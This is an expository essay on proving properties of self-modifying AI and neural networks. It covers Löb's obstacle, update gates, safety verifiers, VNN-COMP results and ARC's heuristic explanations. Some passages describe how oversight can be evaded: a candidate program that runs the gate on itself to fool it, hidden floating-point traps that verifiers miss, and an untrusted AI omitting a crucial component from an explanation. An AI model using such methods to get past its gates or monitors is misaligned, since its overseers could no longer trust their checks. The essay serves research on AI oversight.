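AI has become much better at finding proofs since Schmidhuber's design, but the design has another difficulty. The new code may also contain a proof searcher and act on what it proves. To show that the rewrite is useful, the machine must then show that it can rely on proofs nobody has found yet.

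### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following theorem:

> Let T be a theory that contains PA and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can recognise. If T proves "if A is provable in T, then A", then T proves A.

One might expect T to prove the quoted sentence for every A, since it says only that T is right about A. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only when T proves A anyway. The proof uses Gödel's second theorem:

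1. Suppose T proves "if A is provable in T, then A". Add ¬A to T. The enlarged theory proves that A is not provable in T.
2. If A is not provable in T, adding ¬A to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory can carry out this elementary reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent.
4. Since adding ¬A to T leads to a contradiction, T proves A.

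*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of similar agents, and compares such agents to a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose a controller at the water treatment plant changes a valve setting only after proving in T that the change is safe. It must decide whether to hand over to a faster controller that follows the same rule.

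1. From the new controller's code, the old one can prove that the new one makes a change b only if it has found a proof in T that b is safe.
2. To approve the new controller, the old one must prove in T that every change the new one makes will be safe.
3. For this it needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every b that the new controller might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that statement only for those b that T already proves safe.

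The old controller itself would therefore have to establish that each possible change is safe. There is little point in building a better controller if the old one must work out everything in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean Principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that a theory of trust has to allow for successors whose actions nobody can predict.

The obstacle affects only approval in advance. If the new controller provides its proof that b is safe, the old one can check the proof and accept b. Burgess's finitist similarly had to check translated proofs one at a time.

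### A chain that runs out

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ plus a reflection principle for T₀, the axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. A controller that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂:

| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Strongest theory it can approve for a successor |
|---|---|---|
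| 1 | T₃ | T₂ |
| 2 | T₂ | T₁ |
| 3 | T₁ | T₀ |
| 4 | T₀ | None in this series |

A chain that starts with Tₙ ends after n handovers. If "safe" is a prohibition, each theory only has to prove that the next one is consistent, but this does not make the chain longer.

Starting with a theory stronger than all the numbered ones can lengthen the chain of handovers, but the chain still ends. Let T_ω combine all the numbered theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. A controller that uses T_ω can approve a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but then at most a million handovers remain. The theories' indices decrease with each handover, and, as with the ordinals in Gentzen's proof, any such decreasing sequence must end.

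The loss of strength may not matter much in practice, since most proofs about software need only modest arithmetic and designers could start with a very large n. But the arrangement is unsatisfactory because each generation has weaker axioms than the last, even though people presumably want each one to be more capable.

### Climbing instead of descending

Logicians had already studied such series in the other direction. In 1939 Turing began with a theory, added the axiom that it is consistent, then added the axiom that the result is consistent, and continued past all the finite stages. He showed that every true prohibition becomes provable just after the first infinite stage. In 1962 Feferman added reflection principles instead of consistency axioms and showed that every true statement of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage.

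These results do not give a way to discover the truth, because they depend on how one describes the infinite stages. To prove that a machine M never halts, Turing writes a program that lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on for as long as M keeps running. If M halts, the program instead lists the theory immediately after the whole list.

Let U be the combination of all the listed theories. The next theory adds to U the axiom Con(U), which states that U is consistent. If M halted, U would include this next theory and therefore prove its own consistency, so U would be inconsistent. Since the next theory assumes that U is consistent, it proves that M never halts. But it would also prove this if M did halt, because it would then be inconsistent and prove every statement. One therefore has to know that M never halts before trusting the proof.

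An AI that moved up such a series would have to adopt axioms it could not justify from the ones it already had. People could allow this, but each new axiom would enlarge the trusted base.

### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest solution is to prove the successor safe without relying on the successor's own proofs. In the water tank example, a monitor that enforces the limit on inflow prevents an overflow whatever software sends the commands. A controller that has proved this can approve any successor that doesn't tamper with the monitor, and the same proof covers every later generation. However, no generation can do what the monitor forbids, even after finding a proof that it would be safe. The solution also requires a rule as simple as the inflow limit, which nobody has for most kinds of harm.

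Benja Fallenstein's **parametric polymorphism** lets every generation use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and axioms stating that if κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. A controller acts only if it has proved that the action keeps the plant safe for κ steps. Suppose it can hand over to a successor with the same rule in one step, which it can prove safe directly. If κ is 0, there is nothing more to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the successor's proofs guarantee safety for the κ − 1 steps after the handover, making κ in all. According to the LessWrong discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always approve successors like itself.

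The controller can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so it can't conclude that the plant will be safe tomorrow. People who believe that PA is sound can draw this conclusion from outside the theory, because the new axioms are trivially true when κ is 0, and if everything the theory proves is true for one value of κ, the axioms are also true for the next. The method suits prohibitions but not promises such as "repair the pump eventually". Delaying the repair by any fixed number of steps doesn't break that promise, so each generation could leave the repair to the next.

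In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar added a reflection principle to the proof assistant HOL4. They assumed that a large cardinal exists, used it to construct a model of HOL's logic inside HOL, and showed that whatever the logic proves is true in that model. To extend this to systems that replace themselves, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Their work showed that the idea can work in a real proof assistant, but it requires stronger axioms than verifying almost any program does.

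Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues constructed logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and keep revising their estimates. These probabilities behave like market prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit without limit.

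A logical inductor treats its own later probabilities as reliable, but only in the limit. Roughly, if we condition on it later giving a statement a probability above 90%, its current probability for that statement is already about 90%. Nobody knows how long it takes to reach this point in a particular case, and Demski and colleagues point out that the early probabilities can be almost anything. The result is therefore of little use to someone who has to decide soon whether to approve a successor.

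Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to change its own future decisions. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. One version chooses all its responses together. If the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, and not on how it reaches its decisions, this version has no reason to modify itself, because it could get the same result by choosing the modified behaviour from the start. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

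A second version chooses each response separately, which can lead to coordination failures. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other press is red, it will press red, even though pressing green twice would earn more.

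To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume, among other things, that a self-modification changes only a single response and that the agent already knows how good its later best choice will be. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move is before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. Even a finished theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its goals, whether those goals are good or bad.

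### Gates that approve improvements

Developers usually put an automated gate, such as a test suite or a reviewing AI, between a proposed update and the running system. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can approve every real improvement and nothing else.

Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the current program scores 0. A candidate can run the gate on its own code, then output 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either wrongly approves a candidate that scores no better than the current program or blocks one that scores higher.

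Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, but they extend it to several other arrangements:

- A gate may only have to find one improvement among many proposals. This is also impossible in general, because whatever generates the proposals can produce one that depends on the gate's choice.
- A gate may use random numbers and make errors at most a third of the time. If it always halts, a program can simulate every possible sequence of coin flips, calculate the exact probability of approval and approve whenever it is at least half. The result would be a perfect gate without randomness, which cannot exist.
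- Developers may hide the gate's code. This makes it harder for an attacker to construct the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists.

A gate can avoid false approvals by requiring a proof that the new program scores higher, as the Gödel machine does, but it then misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a program is better than one that scores 0 requires proving that the old program never outputs 1, and no system of certificates covers all such cases.

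Limiting the running time and the number of candidates restores the guarantee. Suppose the gate runs a fixed number of candidates for at most T steps each, and the score counts only answers given within those T steps. The gate can then find an improvement in that score whenever the candidates include one. The trick candidate scores 0 because it has to run the whole gate, which takes more than T steps.

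But the bounded score can rise at every update while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which each update makes one slow correct answer fast and one other slow answer wrong. With six tasks, it goes like this:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
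| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No program here is trying to deceive the gate. If late answers are worthless to users, the bounded score is the right one. Otherwise, developers should occasionally repeat the tests with a longer time limit, as Moser and colleagues recommend. For version 3, this would show that the system now fails three tasks it once solved slowly. It is still unknown how fast the true score can fall when an AI adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

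### Keeping the total risk finite

Even a gate that is rarely wrong can accept many unsafe updates over a long series. If it accepts one unsafe proposal in 10,000, a million such proposals will get about 100 unsafe changes through. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks when a gate can keep the total risk finite without bringing progress to a halt. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and let aₙ be the probability that it accepts a safe one. The two conditions are

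δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite.

If δₙ is 0.006/n², for example, the first sum stays below 0.01, so the chance of ever accepting an unsafe change is below 1%. A finite sum isn't enough on its own, because a sum of 50 would give no useful bound on that chance. The second condition rules out a gate that is safe only because it eventually rejects nearly everything.

Scrivens proves that gates which classify changes by measured features usually cannot meet both conditions. The proof assumes that the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap, so a gate cannot pick out any group of safe changes without some risk of including unsafe ones. Under this assumption, aₙ is at most a constant times δₙ^β, where β is less than 1. For example, if β = 2/3 and δₙ falls like 1/n², aₙ must fall at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), so its sum is finite. The system is therefore likely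 to stop changing after a while.

The difference is large even over a limited period. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the values of δₙ are allowed to add up to 1 over a million steps. If each step brings one safe proposal, the best classifier would accept about 87 of the million, while a sound verifier that recognised half the safe changes would accept 500,000.

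The result has exceptions. A classifier can succeed if the features separate safe from unsafe changes, the number of possible changes is finite, or the system makes only a few updates. It may also meet both conditions if δₙ falls extremely slowly, but it will still accept far fewer safe changes than a verifier.

Scrivens's verifier accepts any change that is small enough. Suppose a robot arm stays at least 10 cm from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios, and someone has proved that changing the controller's parameters by a distance d moves the arm's path by at most 50 × d cm. Any change smaller than 0.2 moves the path by less than 10 cm, so the arm can't hit anything in those scenarios. The accepted settings form a ball around the original ones, and checking whether a change stays inside it takes very little computation.

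The difference between classifiers and verifiers is less fundamental than Scrivens suggests. The verifier's advantage comes from a proof that the ball contains no unsafe settings. A classifier that used distance from the original settings as a feature could apply the same rule. The overlap assumption would then be false, and the limit on classifiers would not apply.

Safe changes also count toward the second condition whether or not they improve the controller. A controller whose settings moved back and forth inside one small ball forever would satisfy it without improving. To move beyond that ball, the controller has to verify its new settings, measure their safety margin and draw another ball around them.

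*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests this. On a controller with 240 parameters, none of the 18 classifiers met both conditions. The verifier let a simulated robot arm improve its performance over a chain of ten balls in parameter space and accepted no unsafe changes. Over 200 training steps, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters moved through 42 successive balls, to a distance of 234 times the radius of a single ball, and Scrivens detected no violations.

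The result for the language model depends on an estimate of how much a change in parameters can affect its behaviour, multiplied by five for safety, and nobody has proved that this margin is enough. In a similar test on the much smaller model GPT-2, "safe" meant only that a measure of text-prediction error stayed below twice its original value. All 50 changes tested inside the ball met this standard, but so did 92 of 100 outside it. The ball method seems promising for small controllers with measurable limits, but its results for language models don't yet show much about harm.

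### Supervisors of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm can determine, for every safe system, whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. The theorem relies on Rice's theorem, applied to the property of staying safe, and on the assumption that the modification can make some safe system unsafe.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that it never helps to have a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. A supervisor weaker than the AI it checks can inspect only part of that AI's behaviour, so the AI can misbehave in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to understand everything would itself be a general, self-modifying AI and would need a supervisor too. Any finite chain of supervisors therefore ends with an unverified system.

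Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, a proof checker can check an AI's proof without understanding the AI or modifying itself. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about towers assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, so it does not cover a fixed checker.

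A gate built around such a checker can keep every version of a self-modifying AI within its specification. It runs the first version and each replacement only with a proof that the version is safe. By induction, every version that runs is safe if the checker is sound and the assumptions behind the proofs hold. Like the gatekeepers discussed earlier, the gate may reject safe changes. This may leave the AI stuck at a version it can't improve with a proof, but it won't make the AI unsafe.

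Gumbau Mezquita lists proof-carrying code among the useful ways to contain an AI, but says each of them sacrifices generality, speed or exactness. This is fair, since a gate that requires proofs rejects some good updates. He also warns that a system may act before anyone has finished checking its latest version. The gate can prevent this by keeping the old version running until the check is done, provided the old version stays safe in the meantime.

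His argument is more persuasive against supervisors that rely on their own judgement, such as a language model that reviews another's work without giving a proof, because all the models in the tower may share the same blind spots.

The Löbian obstacle returns if the AI tries to replace the checker with one that accepts proofs in the same theory, because the AI can't prove in that theory that everything the new checker accepts is true. The AI could still prove that both checkers accept the same proofs, which is enough for someone who already trusts the old one. To move to a stronger theory, people would have to decide whether to accept the new axioms.

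Certification would also require checking that the specification still covers what the successor can do. A rule about valve settings may be enough for a controller that can only move valves, but not for a successor that can also send instructions to staff.

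## What can be proved about neural networks

A gate that requires proofs is useful only if people can prove things about the systems it checks, and most advanced AI systems are neural networks. Proving things about a neural network is hard because the calculation is large and it is difficult to state what it should do. Undecidability isn't the obstacle, because a single pass through a network always halts.

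### Local robustness and interval bounds

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a network as locally robust at an input x if it gives every input within a distance ε of x the same label as x. For a photograph, ε is usually a small limit on how much the brightness of each pixel can change. The label doesn't have to be correct, and the property covers only inputs close to x.

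A network with three neurons answers "cat" when its output y is above 0. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

```
h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y  = h₁ − h₂ + 2.1
```

For the input (1, 0), h₁ and h₂ are both 1 and y is 2.1, so the answer is "cat". To find out whether nearby inputs get the same answer, interval bound propagation carries a range of values through the network instead of a single number:

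| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2 |
| x₂ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1 to 1 |
| x₁ + x₂, and also x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| y according to the intervals | 0.1 to 4.1 | −0.9 to 5.1 |
| y in reality | 1.1 to 3.1 | 0.1 to 4.1 |

For ε = 0.5, the intervals prove robustness. For ε = 1, the network is still robust, but the intervals are too wide to prove it. They ignore the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₁ and x₂, so they allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3 at the same time. This is impossible because h₂ is 3 only at the input (2, −1), where h₁ is 1. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and widens them further.

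The method is sound but incomplete, like Ammann's overapproximations, and it takes little compute. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests interval bounds and more precise related methods on networks with up to 13.6 million neurons.

### Exact answers and their cost

A ReLU is either on and passes its input along, or off and outputs 0. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods find its exact minimum. The example has four combinations to check, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰.

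Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a huge class of hard puzzles. The reason is that a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or not b or c" can be turned into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the network includes the term ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable, which is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, which can reach 0 only if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Proving that the output always stays above 0 therefore means proving that the formula has no solution.

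Like the results on general programs, this result concerns the worst case. The annual competition for network verifiers includes 100 networks that encode such formulas, with up to 100 variables each. In 2026, the best tool solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

That tool, α,β-CROWN, combines cheap bounds with a limited search through cases. Instead of ranges, it keeps formulas in x₁ and x₂, so that shared terms can cancel. When z lies between −1 and 3, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line 0.75(z + 1) and never below αz, for any α from 0 to 1. In the example with ε = 1, this gives

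y ≥ 2.1 + α(x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1).

The tool adjusts α to make the bound as high as it can. At α = 0.75, x₁ cancels and leaves 1.35 + 1.5x₂, which is at least −0.15. This bound is still slightly too low, so the tool splits the problem on whether h₂ is off or on. If h₂ is off, y is at least 2.1. If h₂ is on, it equals x₁ − x₂, and since h₁ is at least x₁ + x₂, y is at least 2.1 + 2x₂.

| Method | Lowest y it allows |
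|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.9 |
| Straight lines, α = 1 | −0.4 |
| Straight lines, α = 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Straight lines, after splitting on h₂ | 0.1 |

One split was enough, so the tool needed two cases instead of four. In larger networks it keeps splitting the cases it can't yet settle. The β in its name refers to a way of including each case's condition, such as "h₂ is on", when calculating the bounds.

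### The 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. Almost a third of the problems involved very small sentence classifiers, and without those the share solved falls to 91%.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
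|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its specifications let only a single pixel vary. The transformers use more complicated operations than ReLU, and the benchmark's designers had removed the cases that were provable with simpler bounds.

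The organisers had also removed the transformer cases with easily found counterexamples, so a tool that reported every remaining case as proved would look perfect. One tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its perfect score is weak evidence. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to trust a claimed proof unless another tool refutes it. They want to require checkable proofs eventually, which would make this field more like the rest of formal verification.

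Vibecheck, which two researchers built with Claude Code in two months, came second. It solved 3,108 problems and gave no answer that the organisers scored as wrong. AI can evidently help write good verifiers, but this doesn't make the underlying problem easier.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. On one set of small colour images, a network trained to resist changes of 8/255 in every pixel correctly labelled 57% of ordinary test images. It was provably both correct and robust on 35%. For a network of the same design trained to resist changes of 2/255, the figures were 84% and 66%.

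### Certificates for controllers

A controller can have a more useful property than robustness around a few inputs: it can keep a system safe forever. Suppose a set of states contains no forbidden state, and the controller never moves the system from a state in the set to one outside it. By induction, a system that starts in the set stays safe forever. Such a set is hard to find, but a neural network can learn a function that marks its boundary. A verifier then checks both conditions for every state. If one fails, the designers can use the counterexample to see where to train further.

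The competition included 12 such problems, for systems described by two to six numbers. α,β-CROWN proved six certificates correct and refuted the other six. Each correct certificate covers every state in the range the designers chose, unlike a robustness proof.

Another kind of certificate, a Lyapunov function, shows that a system settles down. It gives every state a number, a bit like energy, which must fall as the system runs. It can also limit how long settling takes. If the number starts at 1 or below and falls by at least 0.01 per step while it is above 0.1, it reaches 0.1 or less within 90 steps. On a benchmark for a simulated drone, α,β-CROWN proved the required property in 68 regions and found counterexamples in 12.

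That benchmark modeled the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of flight, so a proof about it still depends on how well the network matches a real drone. The system is also tiny, since six numbers describe its state. The method seems well suited to a controller that can only move valves, but nobody has a comparable list of numbers for the state of a conversation.

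### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Verifiers normally prove theorems about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both.

Szász and colleagues used such sums to make a network fail under certain kinds of arithmetic. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added neurons that detect which kind of arithmetic the computer is using. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version detected the order of additions, which depends on the software and hardware. On the same graphics processor with the same software library, it labelled 0.11% of images correctly when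 it received them one by one and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

Every verifier tested missed both the change of precision and a harder trap based on the order of additions. The proofs could be correct for a network that computes with real numbers, but the networks people run use floating-point arithmetic. Bentley's proof of binary search failed for the same reason, since it assumed unbounded integers.

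Only an attacker is likely to make the difference this large. In an ordinary network, rounding will mostly matter for inputs close to the boundary between two labels. But a safety proof should cover attackers, and a downloaded network could contain such a trap. Szász and colleagues think the remedy is to fix the precision and order of every operation, then calculate the bounds in the same way. This is possible, but it rules out some of the parallel processing that makes large networks fast. Rounding the weights to save memory also changes the network, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) extends bounds like those above to cover the resulting error.

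The competition had to deal with the same gap. A counterexample now counts against another tool's proof only if it violates the specification with no numerical tolerance when run in a fixed software environment. If it violates the specification only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against the other tool's proof.

### How far proofs reach into language models

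The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to chatbots, since some detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. But the proofs don't cover the language model that turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier checks only the small network that classifies those numbers, and only within a box that contains the known rephrasings of a sentence. Other rephrasings may fall outside the box.

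To understand a language model, researchers often train a second network to imitate one of its layers using features that people can interpret, such as "this text is about pathogens". A safety auditor who reads those features relies on the imitation being accurate. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words with synonyms, enclosed the resulting internal states of one layer in a continuous region, and used a verifier to bound how far the imitation could differ from the original anywhere in that region.

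They obtained bounds for every layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the imitations got worse in later layers. Training with verification in mind cut the proved bound for one layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived a rephrasing. Part of the reason is that GPT-2 itself is often not robust, and no verifier can prove robustness that a model lacks. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases.

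Each of these proofs covers a single layer. Verifiers can't yet carry a set of sentences through the whole model, so the region for each layer comes from examples, and nobody has proved that it contains everything the earlier layers could produce. As of late 2026, single layers seem to be the largest parts of a general language model for which anyone has proved something about a whole region of inputs. Exact methods work only at much smaller sizes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an exact method for a transformer's first layer, but it checks every corner of a box, so it is feasible only up to 16 dimensions, where there are 2¹⁶ corners. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, which would mean checking 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, or about 10²³¹.

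Verifying a whole model is feasible for one fixed prompt, because we can run the model on it. *Veriphi* (2026) briefly describes BEAVER, a verifier that systematically explores the texts a model might generate. For example, if such a search finds that texts that together have 97% of the probability obey a rule and texts with 1% break it, the chance of a violation is between 1% and 3%. This result applies only to the prompt that was searched, so each new prompt needs a new search.

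### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Randomized smoothing gives up certainty in order to handle large networks. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and the top label has a probability p above one half, then the label can't change within a distance of

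R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. A small shift of the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and can change the probability of a label only so much. In the worst case, the boundary between labels is flat and the shift goes straight towards it. R is the distance at which p would then fall to one half.

The exact value of p is unknown, so it has to be estimated. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies come out as "cat". If p were below 99.3%, this would have less than a 0.1% chance of happening, so we can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99.3% and R is at least 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies came out as "cat", the lower bound on R would rise only to about 1.9.

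The method only requires running the network, so it doesn't matter how large or complicated the network is. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network deployed without the noise. About one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong. The distance is also smaller than it sounds. R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If an attacker spreads a distance of 1.23 evenly over an image with 150,528 values between 0 and 1, each value changes by 0.003, which is less than one of its 255 brightness steps.

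*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks a different kind of statistical guarantee, a limit on the probability that a language model produces a rare unsafe output. Like the evidence from the self-driving car's million miles, such a limit holds only for the distribution of outputs people sampled from.

### Compact proofs

Another way to handle size is to first understand how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They then proved lower bounds on accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million.

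The models attend far more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much for each step up) and copy whatever they attend to. A proof can use this simple mechanism. Because of how attention averages its inputs, a model that is right on all the related sequences with at most three different numbers is also right on the original sequence. To cover 5, 9, 40, 12, it is enough to check sequences like 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. Shorter proofs replace more of the calculation with worst-case assumptions.

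| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Avoid checking every triple of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second, and its bound is another 25 points weaker. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and that among proofs of similar length, a more faithful account of the model gave a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade explanations of networks.

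Noise stopped Gross and colleagues from going further. A trained network contains many small irregularities that serve no apparent purpose. They mostly cancel out, but a proof has to cover the worst possible combination unless it can rule that combination out. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices that their one-layer model multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless.

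### Giving up proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the study, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for networks. It proposes heuristic explanations, which estimate errors instead of bounding them. Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 errors of size 0.01, each positive or negative. Without further information, a proof must allow for a total as large as 100. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1. A heuristic explanation assumes the signs are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

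ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports that a heuristic explanation of the model that finds the largest of four numbers came much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs did. ARC hopes to use the method to estimate the chance of failures too rare to show up in tests.

The case for giving up proof is strong if the noise has as little structure as it seems to. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, AI's new skill at finding proofs won't help much, because there is no short proof to find. Ladner and Althoff's later results support this suspicion, since they could bound single layers but not a whole model.

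Nobody can yet say when a heuristic estimate deserves trust. ARC tried to define an accuracy property that good estimates should have, but had difficulty even with two standard mathematical problems and dropped accuracy as a foundation. *Heuristic explanations*, a summary of ARC's research agenda, describes the current goal as making predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. ARC's executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet in *Returning to ARC*.

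A heuristic explanation also gives much weaker protection against an opponent. A proof can come from anyone, because a checker rejects any missing step. But an untrusted AI could write a heuristic explanation that describes most of a network honestly and leaves out the one component that matters, and the default assumption would be that no such component exists. The digit network of Szász and colleagues had this kind of component. The verifiers missed it too, but an engineer can fix that by verifying the right arithmetic, whereas ARC would first need a rule for when an explanation has left out too much.

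There is little reason to give up proof for small controllers and filters, since the tools already work and are improving. For a whole language model, the realistic options at present are heuristic estimates, statistical bounds or no number at all. Researchers can test heuristics against the exact answer on models small enough for brute force, such as the one that finds the largest number. It would be useful to have someone hide a fault in such a model before the test.
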